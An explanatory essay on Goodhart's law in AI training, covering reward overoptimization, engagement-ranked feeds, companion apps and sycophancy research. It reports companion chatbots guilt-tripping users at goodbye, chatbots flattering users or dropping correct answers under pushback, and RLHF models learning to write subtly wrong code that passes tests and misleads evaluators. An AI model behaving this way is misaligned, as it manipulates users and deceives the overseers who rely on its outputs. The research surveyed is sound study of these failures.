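The reassuring result about shrinking gains assumes a normal distribution, where extreme values are very rare. In a heavy-tailed distribution, such as that of financial market returns, the chance of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x, so extreme values occasionally occur.

Suppose a reply's score is its true value plus an error. True value is normally distributed with a variance of 1, but the error follows a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom. The chance that true value alone exceeds 10 is about 1 in 10²³, while the chance that error alone does is about 1 in 900. If a reply scores above 10, its high score is almost certainly due to error, and its expected true value is only about 0.3.

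In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this gets worse as the score rises. When error is independent of true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, raising the score threshold eventually brings the expected true value of the replies above it back to the average for all replies. When error is still independent but its tail is light enough, expected true value keeps growing with the threshold, provided true value has no upper limit.

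El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of the law, where further optimization is useless, from a strong form, where it does harm. The heavy-tailed result is called "catastrophic", but it is of the weak form because it ends in an average reply. Wahi (2026) describes another example of the weak form in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A change to one system's prompt copied vocabulary that an AI judge favored. This raised the system's pass rate on one of the judge's criteria from 23.1% to 80.0%, but its precision at finding defects stayed the same.

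For selection to cause harm, the error usually also has to depend on the value. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies this case. If V and E are normal but have covariance c, the slope in the formula becomes (var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(E) + 2c). It stays positive as long as true value varies more than error does, so selection still helps. But if error varies more and is strongly negatively correlated with value, the slope can turn negative. With var(V) = 1, var(E) = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and even weak selection for approval makes replies worse. Majka and El-Mhamdi also construct a heavy-tailed case in which the largest errors occur with the lowest values, so strong selection drives true value to its minimum.

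Raters' moral errors are unlikely to be independent of a reply's true value. A blind spot, by definition, makes raters err more on some kinds of cases than on others. For example, raters have little to get wrong when a reply agrees with a user who is in the right, because the reply is both pleasant and correct. If the user is in the wrong, the same pleasant reply has a low true value, but raters may score it nearly as high.

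Kwa and colleagues show that raters' errors can do damage even when they are unbiased. In their example, raters judge very good and very bad replies perfectly. Their ratings of middling replies, with true values between −1 and 1, are right on average but have errors with a standard deviation of 2. Almost all the highest scores then go to middling replies that happened to be overrated, and the expected true value of the replies selected falls to zero. This happens only if most raters make the same error about a given reply, since errors that differ between raters would average out.

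### One blind spot in a hundred replies

A small example shows how selection can make a rare error common. Suppose a chatbot uses best-of-n sampling to answer the man. For 99% of the replies it generates, the judged score equals the true value, which follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The other 1% hit a blind spot, perhaps by describing his spite as self-respect. Their judged scores average 3, also with a standard deviation of 1, but their true value is −1.

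The chance that a blind-spot reply wins is

∫ 0.01 n f(x − 3) [0.99 F(x) + 0.01 F(x − 3)]^(n − 1) dx,

where f is the standard normal density and F is the chance that a standard normal value falls below a given point. Any of the n replies could be the winner. The term 0.01 f(x − 3) gives the density for a particular reply to hit the blind spot and score x, and the bracket gives the chance that all the others score lower. Integrating over x covers every score the winner could have.

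| Candidates (n) | Chance that a blind-spot reply wins | Mean judged score | Mean true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0% | 0.03 | −0.01 |
| 10 | 8.7% | 1.69 | 1.32 |
| 100 | 48.8% | 3.09 | 0.83 |
| 1,000 | 96.3% | 4.52 | −0.82 |

The judged score rises with each row of the table, so a developer who watched only the ratings would see steady progress. But the true value peaks at about 1.4 when n is near 20. By n = 1,000, the user would be better off with a single reply picked at random.

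With 100 candidates, the pool contains on average one blind-spot reply, which scores about 3, while the best ordinary reply scores about 2.5. With 1,000 candidates, the pool contains about ten blind-spot replies, and the best of them scores about 4.5, compared with 3.2 for the best ordinary reply. Checking a random sample would give little warning, because across all the replies the model writes, judged score and true value have a correlation of 0.92, and raters score 99 in 100 exactly right.

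This case is invented, with numbers that favor the worry. Strong selection exploits errors that put replies at the very top of the scale, so overrating a reply isn't enough to make it win. If the blind-spot replies had the same distribution of judged scores as ordinary ones, raters would still overrate them by a full point on average, but they would win only 1% of the time at any n. If their scores clustered tightly around 1, with a standard deviation of 0.2, they would win about 2.5% of the time at n = 5 and almost never at n = 100, because a longer search would find ordinary replies that score higher.

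Small errors of the sort common in psychology experiments therefore have a more limited effect. Suppose flattering wording appears in 10% of candidates and raises a reply's score by 0.22 standard deviations, the corrected estimate for wording effects on moral judgment. With 1,000 candidates, it would appear in about 18% of the winners. The comparison is loose because that estimate is measured in units of the spread among people's answers, and this calculation needs the spread among replies. With a shift of 0.62, the size of the order effect on judgments about the trolley lever, the share would be about 42%.

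The search method also matters. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. Two have a probability of 49% each and true acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third, a "hack", has a probability of 2% and an acceptability of 0.4. The flawed reward is 0.62 for the best output, 0.48 for the next and 0.64 for the hack. Best-of-n selection depends only on how the rewards rank, so the hack is selected whenever it appears among the n samples, which happens 18% of the time at n = 10 and 87% at n = 100. Average acceptability rises from 0.74 with no search to 0.81 at n = 10, then falls to 0.47 at n = 100. Idealized RLHF multiplies each output's probability by e^(βr), where r is the reward, so its effect depends on the size of the hack's lead. Because that lead is only 0.02, β would have to reach about 160 before the hack became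 as likely as the best output.

### Measuring the rise and fall

To study this in real models, researchers measure how far optimization has moved a model from where it started, usually with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL. KL is the average, over the new model's replies, of the logarithm of how many times more likely the new model is to give each reply than the old one was. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.4 for n = 10, 3.6 for n = 100 and 5.9 for n = 1,000.

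Gao and colleagues were the first to measure overoptimization of reward models carefully. Their "gold" reward model, which stood in for human raters, had 6 billion parameters, and the proxies that learned from it had between 3 million and 3 billion. The prompts were everyday instructions of many kinds, with no particular focus on moral questions. Writing d for the square root of KL, they found that the gold score followed

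d(a − b·d) for best-of-n, and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. They settled on the best-of-n formula using searches of up to 1,000 replies, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

In the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = a/2b and returns to its starting value at d = a/b. Doubling d takes many more candidates, however. If the score peaked at n = 10, the gain would not disappear until n was about 740. In the formula for reinforcement learning, the score peaks at d = e^(a/b − 1).

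Gao and colleagues attribute *a* to regressional Goodhart and *b* mostly to extremal Goodhart. The first makes the gold score climb more slowly than the proxy score, and the second makes it eventually fall. Larger reward models had a smaller *b*. The size of the language model mattered less than one might expect. A 6-billion-parameter model gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL.

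Heavy-tailed error could explain why extra optimization stops helping, so Kwa and colleagues looked for it in two public reward models. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, even though an automated search for high-scoring text might have turned up extreme cases. They concluded that the decline Gao and colleagues measured probably comes from dependence between error and value, but they could not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the public ones.

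If a scorer does have heavy-tailed errors, keeping KL low gives little protection. In the Student's t example, a model that gives replies scoring above 1,000 once in every 1,000 answers raises its average score by about 1.5 at a KL of only 0.013, compared with a KL of 0.19 for choosing the better of two replies. A model can therefore look almost unchanged while most of its apparent improvement is error.

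The problem also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization and similar methods train a language model directly on people's comparisons. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested three of these methods on summarizing Reddit posts, with GPT-4 judging the summaries. Quality rose and then fell as the permitted KL grew, and the formula for reinforcement learning fitted the curve well. Models with a loose KL limit often did best after only a quarter of the training data. The largest model, at 6.9 billion parameters, declined less than the smallest, and showed little or no decline with one of the three methods.

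### How much optimization the data can support

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) study how the safe amount of optimization depends on the number of comparisons, a question Gao and colleagues left open. They model the true reward of each possible reply as a draw from a normal distribution. The best of N draws lies about √(2 log N) standard deviations above the average. M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies and provide no information about any others. So however hard a system searches, M comparisons can't support a better choice than the best of about 2M replies. A KL limit of K similarly caps the gain at √(2K) standard deviations. The achievable gain therefore grows like the square root of K or of log M, whichever is smaller.

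The practical advice is to let the limit K grow in proportion to log M, because a tighter limit wastes information and a looser one risks exploiting the proxy's mistakes. This doesn't determine the number of candidates, n, very precisely. The theory's upper and lower bounds on K differ by roughly a factor of two, and n grows exponentially with K, so the safe n could be anywhere from about √M to about M. For 300,000 comparisons, that is several hundred to several hundred thousand candidates.

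Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with between 600 and 300,000 comparisons (M), on prompts that ranged from code and mathematics to general conversation. The peak gold score grew like √(log M), as predicted, though log M fitted almost as well for their smallest proxy. M and √M fitted much worse. Human feedback therefore has steeply diminishing returns. According to the formula, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the achievable gain by only about 40%.

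### A machine in place of the rater

In all these experiments, the "true" reward is another model's output. Gao and colleagues used a reward model, Aouad and colleagues used a larger one with 70 billion parameters, and Rafailov and colleagues used GPT-4. None of the curves shows the errors of human raters, which Gao and colleagues said they had left out.

The algebra of value and error also applies to human raters. When Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed about a third of the labels, the same pattern appeared. Unlike random noise, errors from a shared blind spot all point the same way, so they don't average out. More comparisons therefore raise the safe limit on KL for the proxy's own errors but don't change the limit for the raters' shared errors.

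New feedback has the same weakness. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that retraining reward models on updated human feedback slows overoptimization, with smaller gains each round. New comparisons can correct a reward model that has drifted from the raters' judgments, but they still contain the raters' own errors.

### When the effect fails

Wahi points out that if people overrate everything by the same amount, the ranking is still correct and so is the choice. A rater who is too generous to all advice is therefore less of a problem than one who is too generous only to advice that excuses the user.

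Small, bounded errors are also fairly safe. If no judgment is off by more than δ, the winning reply is at most 2δ worse than the best one available, because the winner scored at least as high and each of the two scores can be off by δ. This guarantee is weak when δ is large compared with the differences between good and bad replies, as it is for the man and his sister. The maximum rating people can give doesn't bound the error, because a reply with that rating can still do enormous harm.

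Even a large error may be only a temporary problem if it stays fixed while quality varies. Suppose raters overrate every blind-spot reply by exactly 4 points, so that among these replies the higher-scoring ones are still better. Mean true value then falls from 1.34 at n = 10 to 0.67 at n = 1,000, but recovers to about 2.9 at n = 1,000,000 because the search starts to find the best of the overrated replies. Wahi lists this fall and recovery among several shapes the curve can take, along with steady improvement and immediate decline. We can't predict which shape to expect just from knowing that the measure is imperfect.

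Independent errors with light tails produce only the shrinking gains described earlier. That is reassuring when the errors come from tired or careless raters, who might misread any reply, but much less so when they come from a bias toward particular content.

A weak search can also leave people better off despite a serious blind spot, as the row for n = 10 shows. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves something similar for far more capable agents that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes, in a world where most outcomes are nearly worthless to people. An untrained robot falls over and does little damage, while a moderately capable one can be useful. An extremely capable one finds whatever outcome scores highest, which is very unlikely to be good unless its designers have supplied an impractically large amount of information about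 what they want. The result depends on a vast space of outcomes and an agent able to reach them. It applies less directly to a chatbot choosing among a few hundred short replies, though people have proposed limiting search as a remedy for both.

Finally, selection can't pick a reply that the model never writes. If blind-spot replies made up one in a million candidates instead of one in a hundred, a pool of 1,000 would contain one at most 0.1% of the time. This protection is stronger for best-of-n, which always samples from the original model, than for reinforcement learning, which samples from a model that changes a little at each step. A kind of flattery that is too rare to matter at first can become more common as training rewards milder forms of it.

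## What have engagement-ranked feeds and companion apps shown?

A social media feed selects among posts by millions of people, while a chatbot can select only among replies it writes. *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good* puts the number of new posts on Twitter, now called X, at about 400 million a day, of which a user reads a few hundred. A pool that large will contain almost anything that provokes people, so feeds are a good place to look for the effects of strong selection. However, feeds select for reactions, and people also react to things they disapprove of.

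### How a feed ranks posts

The platform removes illegal material, picks a set of candidate posts for each user and puts these in order. The order depends on predictions of what the user will do. According to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Twitter's ranking in April 2023 used ten predictions, such as whether the user would retweet a post, reply to it, watch its video or linger on it for at least two minutes. In a ranking of this kind, the platform multiplies each predicted probability p by a weight w and adds up the results:

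score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₀p₁₀.

The weights a feed gives to predicted reactions can matter as much as the predictions themselves. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, report that X has weighted a predicted reply up to 27 times as heavily as a predicted "like". Suppose a user has a 5% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 0.1% chance of replying to it. They would never like a stranger's insult to their political party, but have a 1% chance of replying angrily. With a weight of 1 for likes and 27 for replies, the photo scores 0.077 and the insult scores 0.27, so the insult ranks higher.

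Platforms revise the measures they use to rank posts, as Facebook did in 2018, citing wellbeing. Many also survey users about individual posts, but Milli and colleagues say that engagement still has the most influence on ranking.

### Why outrage is a candidate blind spot

In a 2017 talk at the Oxford Martin School, *Moral outrage in the digital age*, the psychologist Molly Crockett traced moral outrage to small foraging groups, where judging and punishing wrongdoers could deter further harm and help people cooperate. Her article of the same title (Crockett, 2017) adds that people used to learn from gossip whom they could trust locally. Platforms funded by advertising have a different reason to spread news of wrongdoing, which is to earn revenue. Crockett argues that their algorithms promote whatever people are most likely to share, even if it is false or does the sharers no good. The Christian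 Science Monitor's *How digital media fuels moral outrage* also reports her claims that people feel more outrage at immoral acts they encounter online than at those they encounter through traditional media, and that likes arriving at unpredictable times make expressing outrage a habit.

A feed can draw on far more outrageous acts than a village can because it covers far more people. Suppose one person in a hundred does something truly outrageous each year. A village of 150 people then produces one or two cases a year, while a country of 300 million produces about 8,000 a day. A feed could show its users fifty new, real cases every morning even if people behave no worse than they did in the village.

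A reader who gets angry about fifty offenses in a feed may be right to be angry about each one. Any mistake would lie in what the reader concludes about everyone else, or in the punishment. Ten thousand people can each send an offender a mild rebuke they consider fair, and together inflict a punishment that none of them would consider fair. That would be a moral error by the senders' own standards, but most research on feeds has measured other things, such as which posts spread and how people feel about their political opponents.

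### What Twitter's ranking selected

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users and compared the ranked feed with a chronological one. They used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each user, and also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, reporting what emotions each tweet's author seemed to express, how the tweet made them feel, and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

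The ranked tweets expressed more anger than the recent ones, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They contained more hostility between political camps (0.24), and reading them left people feeling worse about their opponents (0.17) and slightly better about their own side (0.08). People's choice of accounts doesn't explain the extra anger, because the recent tweets came from the accounts they followed.

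Participants rated the ranked tweets only slightly higher overall (by 0.06) and rated the ranked political tweets lower (by 0.18), even though Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed keeps people on the platform longer. This is mostly evidence that ranking changed what people saw. The gap between what people said they wanted and what held their attention might also reflect weak self-control, but nobody asked the participants whether they had ever tried to stop reading.

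The result closest to moral error comes from a third feed, which Milli and colleagues built from the ten tweets each person most wanted out of the roughly twenty they had rated. This feed was less hostile than Twitter's, but almost all of the reduction was in attacks on the reader's own side, while attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Someone who objects to hostility only when it comes from opponents may be excusing in allies what they would condemn in others, or may think the opponents deserve it. The feed may also have had few civil tweets from the other side to include, because it drew on only about twenty tweets per person, about half of them chosen for engagement.

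Epstein and colleagues found a related gap between users' values and the values expressed in the posts X's algorithm promoted. In September and October 2024, they asked 715 American X users about their basic values, such as tradition or caring for others, and used a language model to label the values in posts. The accounts people followed tended to share their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. But among posts from those accounts, the ones the algorithm promoted leaned slightly the other way, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats (−0.23) than for Republicans (−0.04), and in a repeat of the study the Republicans' figure was slightly positive.

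Replies are a possible cause. Participants mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but the values in the posts they replied to were almost unrelated to their own. A user who replies "this is disgraceful" to a post has made a moral judgment, perhaps a correct one, but the ranking system counts the reply as engagement and shows the user more posts like it. Engagement ranking can therefore go wrong even when nobody has made a moral error. Epstein and colleagues propose a feedback loop in which people confront what they reject and so receive more of it. They have not tested the loop causally, and their records of individual engagement came from only 149 people.

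### Does moral language spread further?

In 2017, William Brady and colleagues studied tweets about gun control, same-sex marriage and climate change, and estimated that each additional moral-emotional word, such as "kill" or "protest", increased a tweet's retweets by about 20%. Burton, Cruz and Hahn (2021), in *Reconsidering Evidence of Moral Contagion in Online Social Networks*, got the same result from the original data, but found that such words predicted more sharing in only two of six other collections of tweets, on subjects from COVID-19 to Brexit.

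Burton and colleagues then tried a deliberately absurd predictor, the number of times the letters X, Y and Z appear in a tweet. A higher count predicted more sharing in four of the six collections, and in five, the letter count alone predicted sharing better than the number of moral-emotional words did. They argue that correlations like these, which they don't think are causal, are easy to find in data this large and messy, where a few tweets have 100,000 retweets and most have none. They could make the effect of moral words come out positive, negative or absent, depending on which outliers they removed and which other variables they controlled for.

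Brady, Rathje and colleagues replied with *Estimating the effect size of moral contagion in online networks* (2025), which combined a preregistered replication with a meta-analysis. In the replication, which covered 849,266 messages, each moral-emotional word was associated with a 15% increase in sharing. Pooling 27 studies from five laboratories gave an estimate of 12%, with a plausible range of 6% to 19%. At 12% per word, a message with three such words would be about 40% more likely to be shared than one with none.

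This largely answers the objection that the pattern was limited to the first three topics. It doesn't answer the objection about X, Y and Z, because more correlations can't show that the words themselves caused the sharing. The pattern also varies by subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* found that on Chinese social media, moral-emotional language spread widely when people blamed individuals, but the effect weakened or even reversed when the issue was governance.

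To show that people had made a mistake, a researcher would need an independent check on what they believed. Proving that moral-emotional words make posts spread would not be enough, because "compassion" counts as a moral-emotional word and an accurate report of a massacre can hardly avoid such language.

In *Overperception of moral outrage in online social networks inflates beliefs about intergroup hostility* (2023), Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues asked Twitter users, around the time they posted, how outraged they felt, and compared their answers with readers' impressions. Readers overestimated the outrage, especially those who spent more time using social media to learn about politics. In follow-up experiments, overestimating individuals' outrage led people to overestimate the outrage of whole groups, and to think the groups more extreme and more accepting of hostility than they were.

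Brady told the news service Nordot that authors who exaggerate their feelings could explain part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Either way, readers are making a factual error, which could lead to a moral one. A person who believes that the other side is furious may think it fair to treat them harshly, and might withdraw that judgment on learning how they actually felt. The experiments measured beliefs about hostility but did not test whether those beliefs affect moral judgments.

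### Changing the feed to see whether people change

In *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025) changed the feeds of X users during the 2024 presidential campaign, without the company's help. A browser extension intercepted each participant's feed, and a language model checked political posts for eight attitudes, including animosity toward the other party and support for political violence. The researchers moved posts with at least four of these attitudes far down some participants' feeds and added more such posts to other participants' feeds. Control groups kept their normal feeds. The experiment lasted ten days, the researchers changed feeds only on the last seven, and 1,256 people finished it.

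On a thermometer from 0 to 100, participants who saw fewer hostile posts rated the opposing party 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group did, and those who saw more rated it 2.5 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate these shifts with about three years of change in American polarization. The shifts are small on the 100-degree scale, and the confidence intervals nearly reach zero (0.15 to 4.06 degrees for the warmer group). Anger and sadness changed by four or five points out of 100 while people were scrolling, but a survey afterward showed no lasting difference. About three-quarters of participants said the extension had not affected their experience.

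Participants' feelings about roughly half the country changed because a program had moved some posts, a reason none of them would give to justify those feelings. In that respect the result resembles a framing effect. But posts are also evidence about what political opponents are like, and it can be reasonable to respond to evidence that someone else selected. The experiment shows that exposure changes attitudes, but it doesn't show that either the earlier or the later attitude was wrong.

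The study also doesn't show what a platform's own ranking would do, because the researchers chose which posts to move. Hostile political posts in the study drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, which is surprising if *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, an earlier correlational study of Facebook and Twitter, is right. But the posts had already passed through X's ranking. If hostility helps a post get into the feed, a moderate post that also gets in probably has some other appeal, such as being funny or important, so the two kinds could draw similar engagement within the feed.

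In the best-known experiments on ranking, academics working with Meta moved some Facebook and Instagram users from ranked feeds to chronological ones during the 2020 US election. The users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but surveys taken up to three months later found no detectable change in their polarization or political attitudes. Related experiments on posts from like-minded sources and on reshared posts also found no effect on attitudes.

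*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a seven-week experiment from the summer of 2023 that randomly assigned X users to the ranked or the chronological feed. Of the 4,965 who completed the study, about three-quarters had been using the ranked feed beforehand. Turning it off had no detectable effect on their political views, as at Meta. But people who had been using the chronological feed became more conservative in their views when they were switched to the ranked feed. For example, 25% of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed.

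Gauthier and colleagues think the difference comes from the accounts people follow. The algorithm promoted political activists and showed far fewer posts from news organizations. Users new to it began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would then also appear in a chronological feed. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in the chronological feed was nine percentage points higher for people who had switched to the ranked feed than for people who had not. So when an experiment turns the algorithm off, as Meta's did, the algorithm has already influenced which accounts the participants follow.

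The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the rest, and may also have differed in unmeasured ways, such as how much they wanted to control what they saw. The shift also seems to have occurred mainly among Republicans and independents, and it was observed on only one platform under one owner.

Piccardi and colleagues found a change in feelings toward the other party, while Gauthier and colleagues found none in either direction. The difference in treatments may explain this. Piccardi and colleagues removed or added one kind of post and left most of the feed alone, whereas a chronological feed changes nearly everything and may bring in some hostile posts as it drops others. Piccardi and colleagues also admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, and surveyed them the day after the experiment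 ended. The experiments suggest that a targeted change can slightly shift feelings toward the other party in the short run, and that the ordinary algorithm can shift opinions on current issues when people first encounter it. None of them can detect a slower effect that Milli and colleagues raise as a possibility, in which people who post learn what the ranking promotes and write more of it for everyone, including the control group.

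The five-point difference over whether the Trump investigations were acceptable could reflect moral error or different information. The question is partly moral, and the random feed setting that caused the difference has no bearing on the answer. But the two groups also read different things for seven weeks, and we can't tell from the experiment which group was better informed. A stronger test would give both groups the same arguments for and against the investigations and check whether the difference disappeared.

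### Guilt at the moment of goodbye

Companion apps such as Replika and Character.ai offer conversation with an artificial friend, partner or fictional character. Many earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases or advertising, so they profit when people stay. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) found that users often say goodbye before they leave. They did so in 11% to 23% of conversations across three chatbot datasets, and in more than half of the longest conversations in some of the data. An app could therefore detect a goodbye and respond to it.

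The researchers had a language model play the user in six popular companion apps, exchange four messages and then say goodbye, 200 times per app. In five of the apps, 37% of the replies to the goodbye used emotional manipulation, ranging from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Replies suggesting that leaving would hurt the companion made up 21% of the manipulative replies, or about 8% of all replies to a goodbye in the five apps.

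De Freitas and colleagues then tested the effect on 1,161 adults, who chatted with a companion called Jessie for 15 minutes and said goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange that ended with one of the same replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app. The neutral reply was worded differently in this experiment.

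| Jessie's reply to a goodbye | Average time stayed | Messages sent | Intention to quit the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| A plea that it exists only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |
| A complaint that the user has not answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in role-play | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
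| A hint that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |

The needy plea kept people for an extra 26 seconds on average, but guilt doesn't seem to have been the reason. Participants rated how guilty, angry, curious and entertained they had felt, and neither guilt nor enjoyment explained who stayed. Curiosity explained much of the effect of "one more thing", and anger explained some of the extra messages after the other replies. De Freitas and colleagues read 250 of the conversations that continued and found that about three-quarters of the participants had repeated that they were leaving. After the needy plea, 54% answered politely, and some participants kept reassuring a chatbot that said it feared being left alone.

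If Jessie has no feelings or interests, nobody can wrong it by leaving, and a person who stays from a sense of duty is mistaken, partly about what Jessie is and partly about what we owe to such a thing. If a companion could be wronged, staying out of consideration for it might be right. But the experiment doesn't show that people believed they had a duty. Someone can say "take care" to a machine out of habit, as people thank voice assistants, and it takes only a few seconds. The participants who kept writing while insisting that they had to go look more like people having a small lapse of self-control, because they knew they wanted to leave and were slow to do it.

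Long-term users may respond differently. De Freitas and colleagues note that guilt usually needs an established relationship, which a paid 15-minute chat with an unfamiliar chatbot can't provide. Some Replika users reported something like grief when the company removed erotic role-play from the app, so at least some people form bonds strong enough for a plea to make them feel guilty. A second experiment found no difference in how long people stayed after 5-minute and 15-minute chats, but it tested only the "one more thing" reply, which relies on curiosity rather than guilt.

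We also don't know that selection produced these replies. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that commercial incentives are responsible. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, fits their view because it had no manipulative replies and sold no premium add-ons, but one app is weak evidence. Users create many of the characters on the other apps, and some of them presumably want a clingy one. If a company did choose replies by how long people stayed, it would choose "One more thing" over the needy plea, because it kept people more than twice as long. "One more thing" also made people no more inclined to quit than a neutral goodbye did, so a company that also watched for complaints would have no reason to drop it.

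## What do language models learn when they are trained on human approval?

Researchers can see companion apps' clingy goodbyes but not the training that may have produced them. They have studied more of the process for general-purpose chatbots: which replies raters choose, which replies reward models score highly, and how models behave after training on those choices or scores. Most of this work measures agreement with the user, which only partly overlaps with moral error.

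### What raters choose

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) tested five chatbots from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, all trained on human feedback. The chatbots praised the same argument or poem more when the user claimed to like it and less when the user claimed to dislike it. When a user answered a correct reply with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", the chatbots often backed down. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions. Even a user's hesitant suggestion of a wrong answer lowered accuracy, by as much as 27% in one model.

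Because all five models behaved this way, Sharma, Tong and colleagues suspected that the cause was the training method the models shared. They took 15,000 comparisons that Anthropic had collected from raters and had GPT-4 compare the two replies in each on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy. They then used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature raised the chance that raters would choose a reply, with the other features held equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, though not always the best. Raters also favored truthful replies, and no single feature changed the chance by more than about six percentage points.

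A preference of six percentage points can have a large effect after training. In the reward model formula given earlier, a 56% chance of winning corresponds to a lead of 0.24 points in reward. Idealized RLHF would then roughly double the odds of the agreeable reply at β = 3 and multiply them by 11 at β = 10. But training also amplifies everything else that raters like, including truthfulness, so we can't predict the result from one feature. When Sharma, Tong and colleagues optimized replies more strongly against the reward model used to train Claude 2, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

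They also scored replies with the same reward model after adding a dialogue in which the user explicitly asks for the truth. Best-of-n selection with these scores produced more truthful replies than with the ordinary scores. The reward model had evidently learned something about which replies were true, but its ordinary scores only partly reflected it.

Preferring agreement is a fault only when the user is wrong. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore had a language model judge whether users' claims in three human preference datasets were valid. The same model graded replies on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often raters preferred the more validating reply than the less validating one.

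| Collection | All claims | Valid factual claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The overall preference is weak, and the most common result in all three collections was a tie. Much of the preference is also harmless, since raters should like a reply that confirms a correct claim. The collections differ sharply in the last column, which is the one that bears on moral error.

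Differences between the raters may explain this result. HH-RLHF, the collection that Sharma, Tong and colleagues analyzed, comes from crowdworkers who chose the more helpful reply as if they had written the request. Community Alignment comes from annotators in five countries, in a project designed to study diverse values. Chatbot Arena is a public site where people ask two models their own questions and vote for the better answer. Its voters most resemble the man who kept his sister waiting, because they may be asking about their own quarrels. They also favored validation more when the claim was more consequential (a gap of 16.3 points at high stakes, versus 7.8 at low stakes), while the crowdworkers favored it less.

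This is the most direct evidence so far that people can reward a chatbot for endorsing a moral mistake, but it has weaknesses. The two replies in a Chatbot Arena vote usually come from different models, so the more validating one may also have been clearer or better informed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues report results for every category with more than 100 comparisons. In a category with only slightly more than 100, a gap of two or three points could easily be due to chance, though a gap of 23 probably would not be. The "invalid" labels also came from a language model. The grading system agreed with human labels about 92% of the time in two checks, but nobody tested whether the users would have withdrawn their claims after hearing the other side.

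A reward model could learn to favor agreement with the user even from sound data. If most users in the data are right, raters will mostly have good reasons to reward validation, but the model may learn to reward it even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest balancing the data so that it contains enough cases where the user needs correcting.

A chatbot's agreeableness can also come from sources other than human ratings. Some developers use a language model as the judge during training. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model against judges instructed to emphasize values such as supportiveness or social harmony, chosen because they seemed likely to make a judge favor sycophancy. The model endorsed claims it should have challenged about 3 percentage points more often than when the judges played down those values. Placing a matching profile of the user just before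 the question had a larger effect without any further training, raising inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models. A chatbot with a memory feature may therefore flatter someone partly because of the information about that person in its prompt.

### Errors that raters don't catch

Raters can also choose a bad answer because they can't tell that it's bad. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after RLHF, on tasks with known solutions. It found that RLHF can make a model better at persuading people that its wrong answers are right. On programming tasks, the model learned to write partly incorrect programs that still passed every test the evaluators had devised. These programs were harder to read and contained fewer of the common errors that people look for.

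Wen and colleagues used ordinary training practices and did not set out to produce a deceptive model. They contrast their result with experiments in which researchers design a reward to be exploited. They also found that methods that detect deliberately trained deception do not reliably detect the unintended kind. A program whose faults are hidden from a hurried reviewer scores as well as a correct one, so the model needed no plan to mislead anyone.

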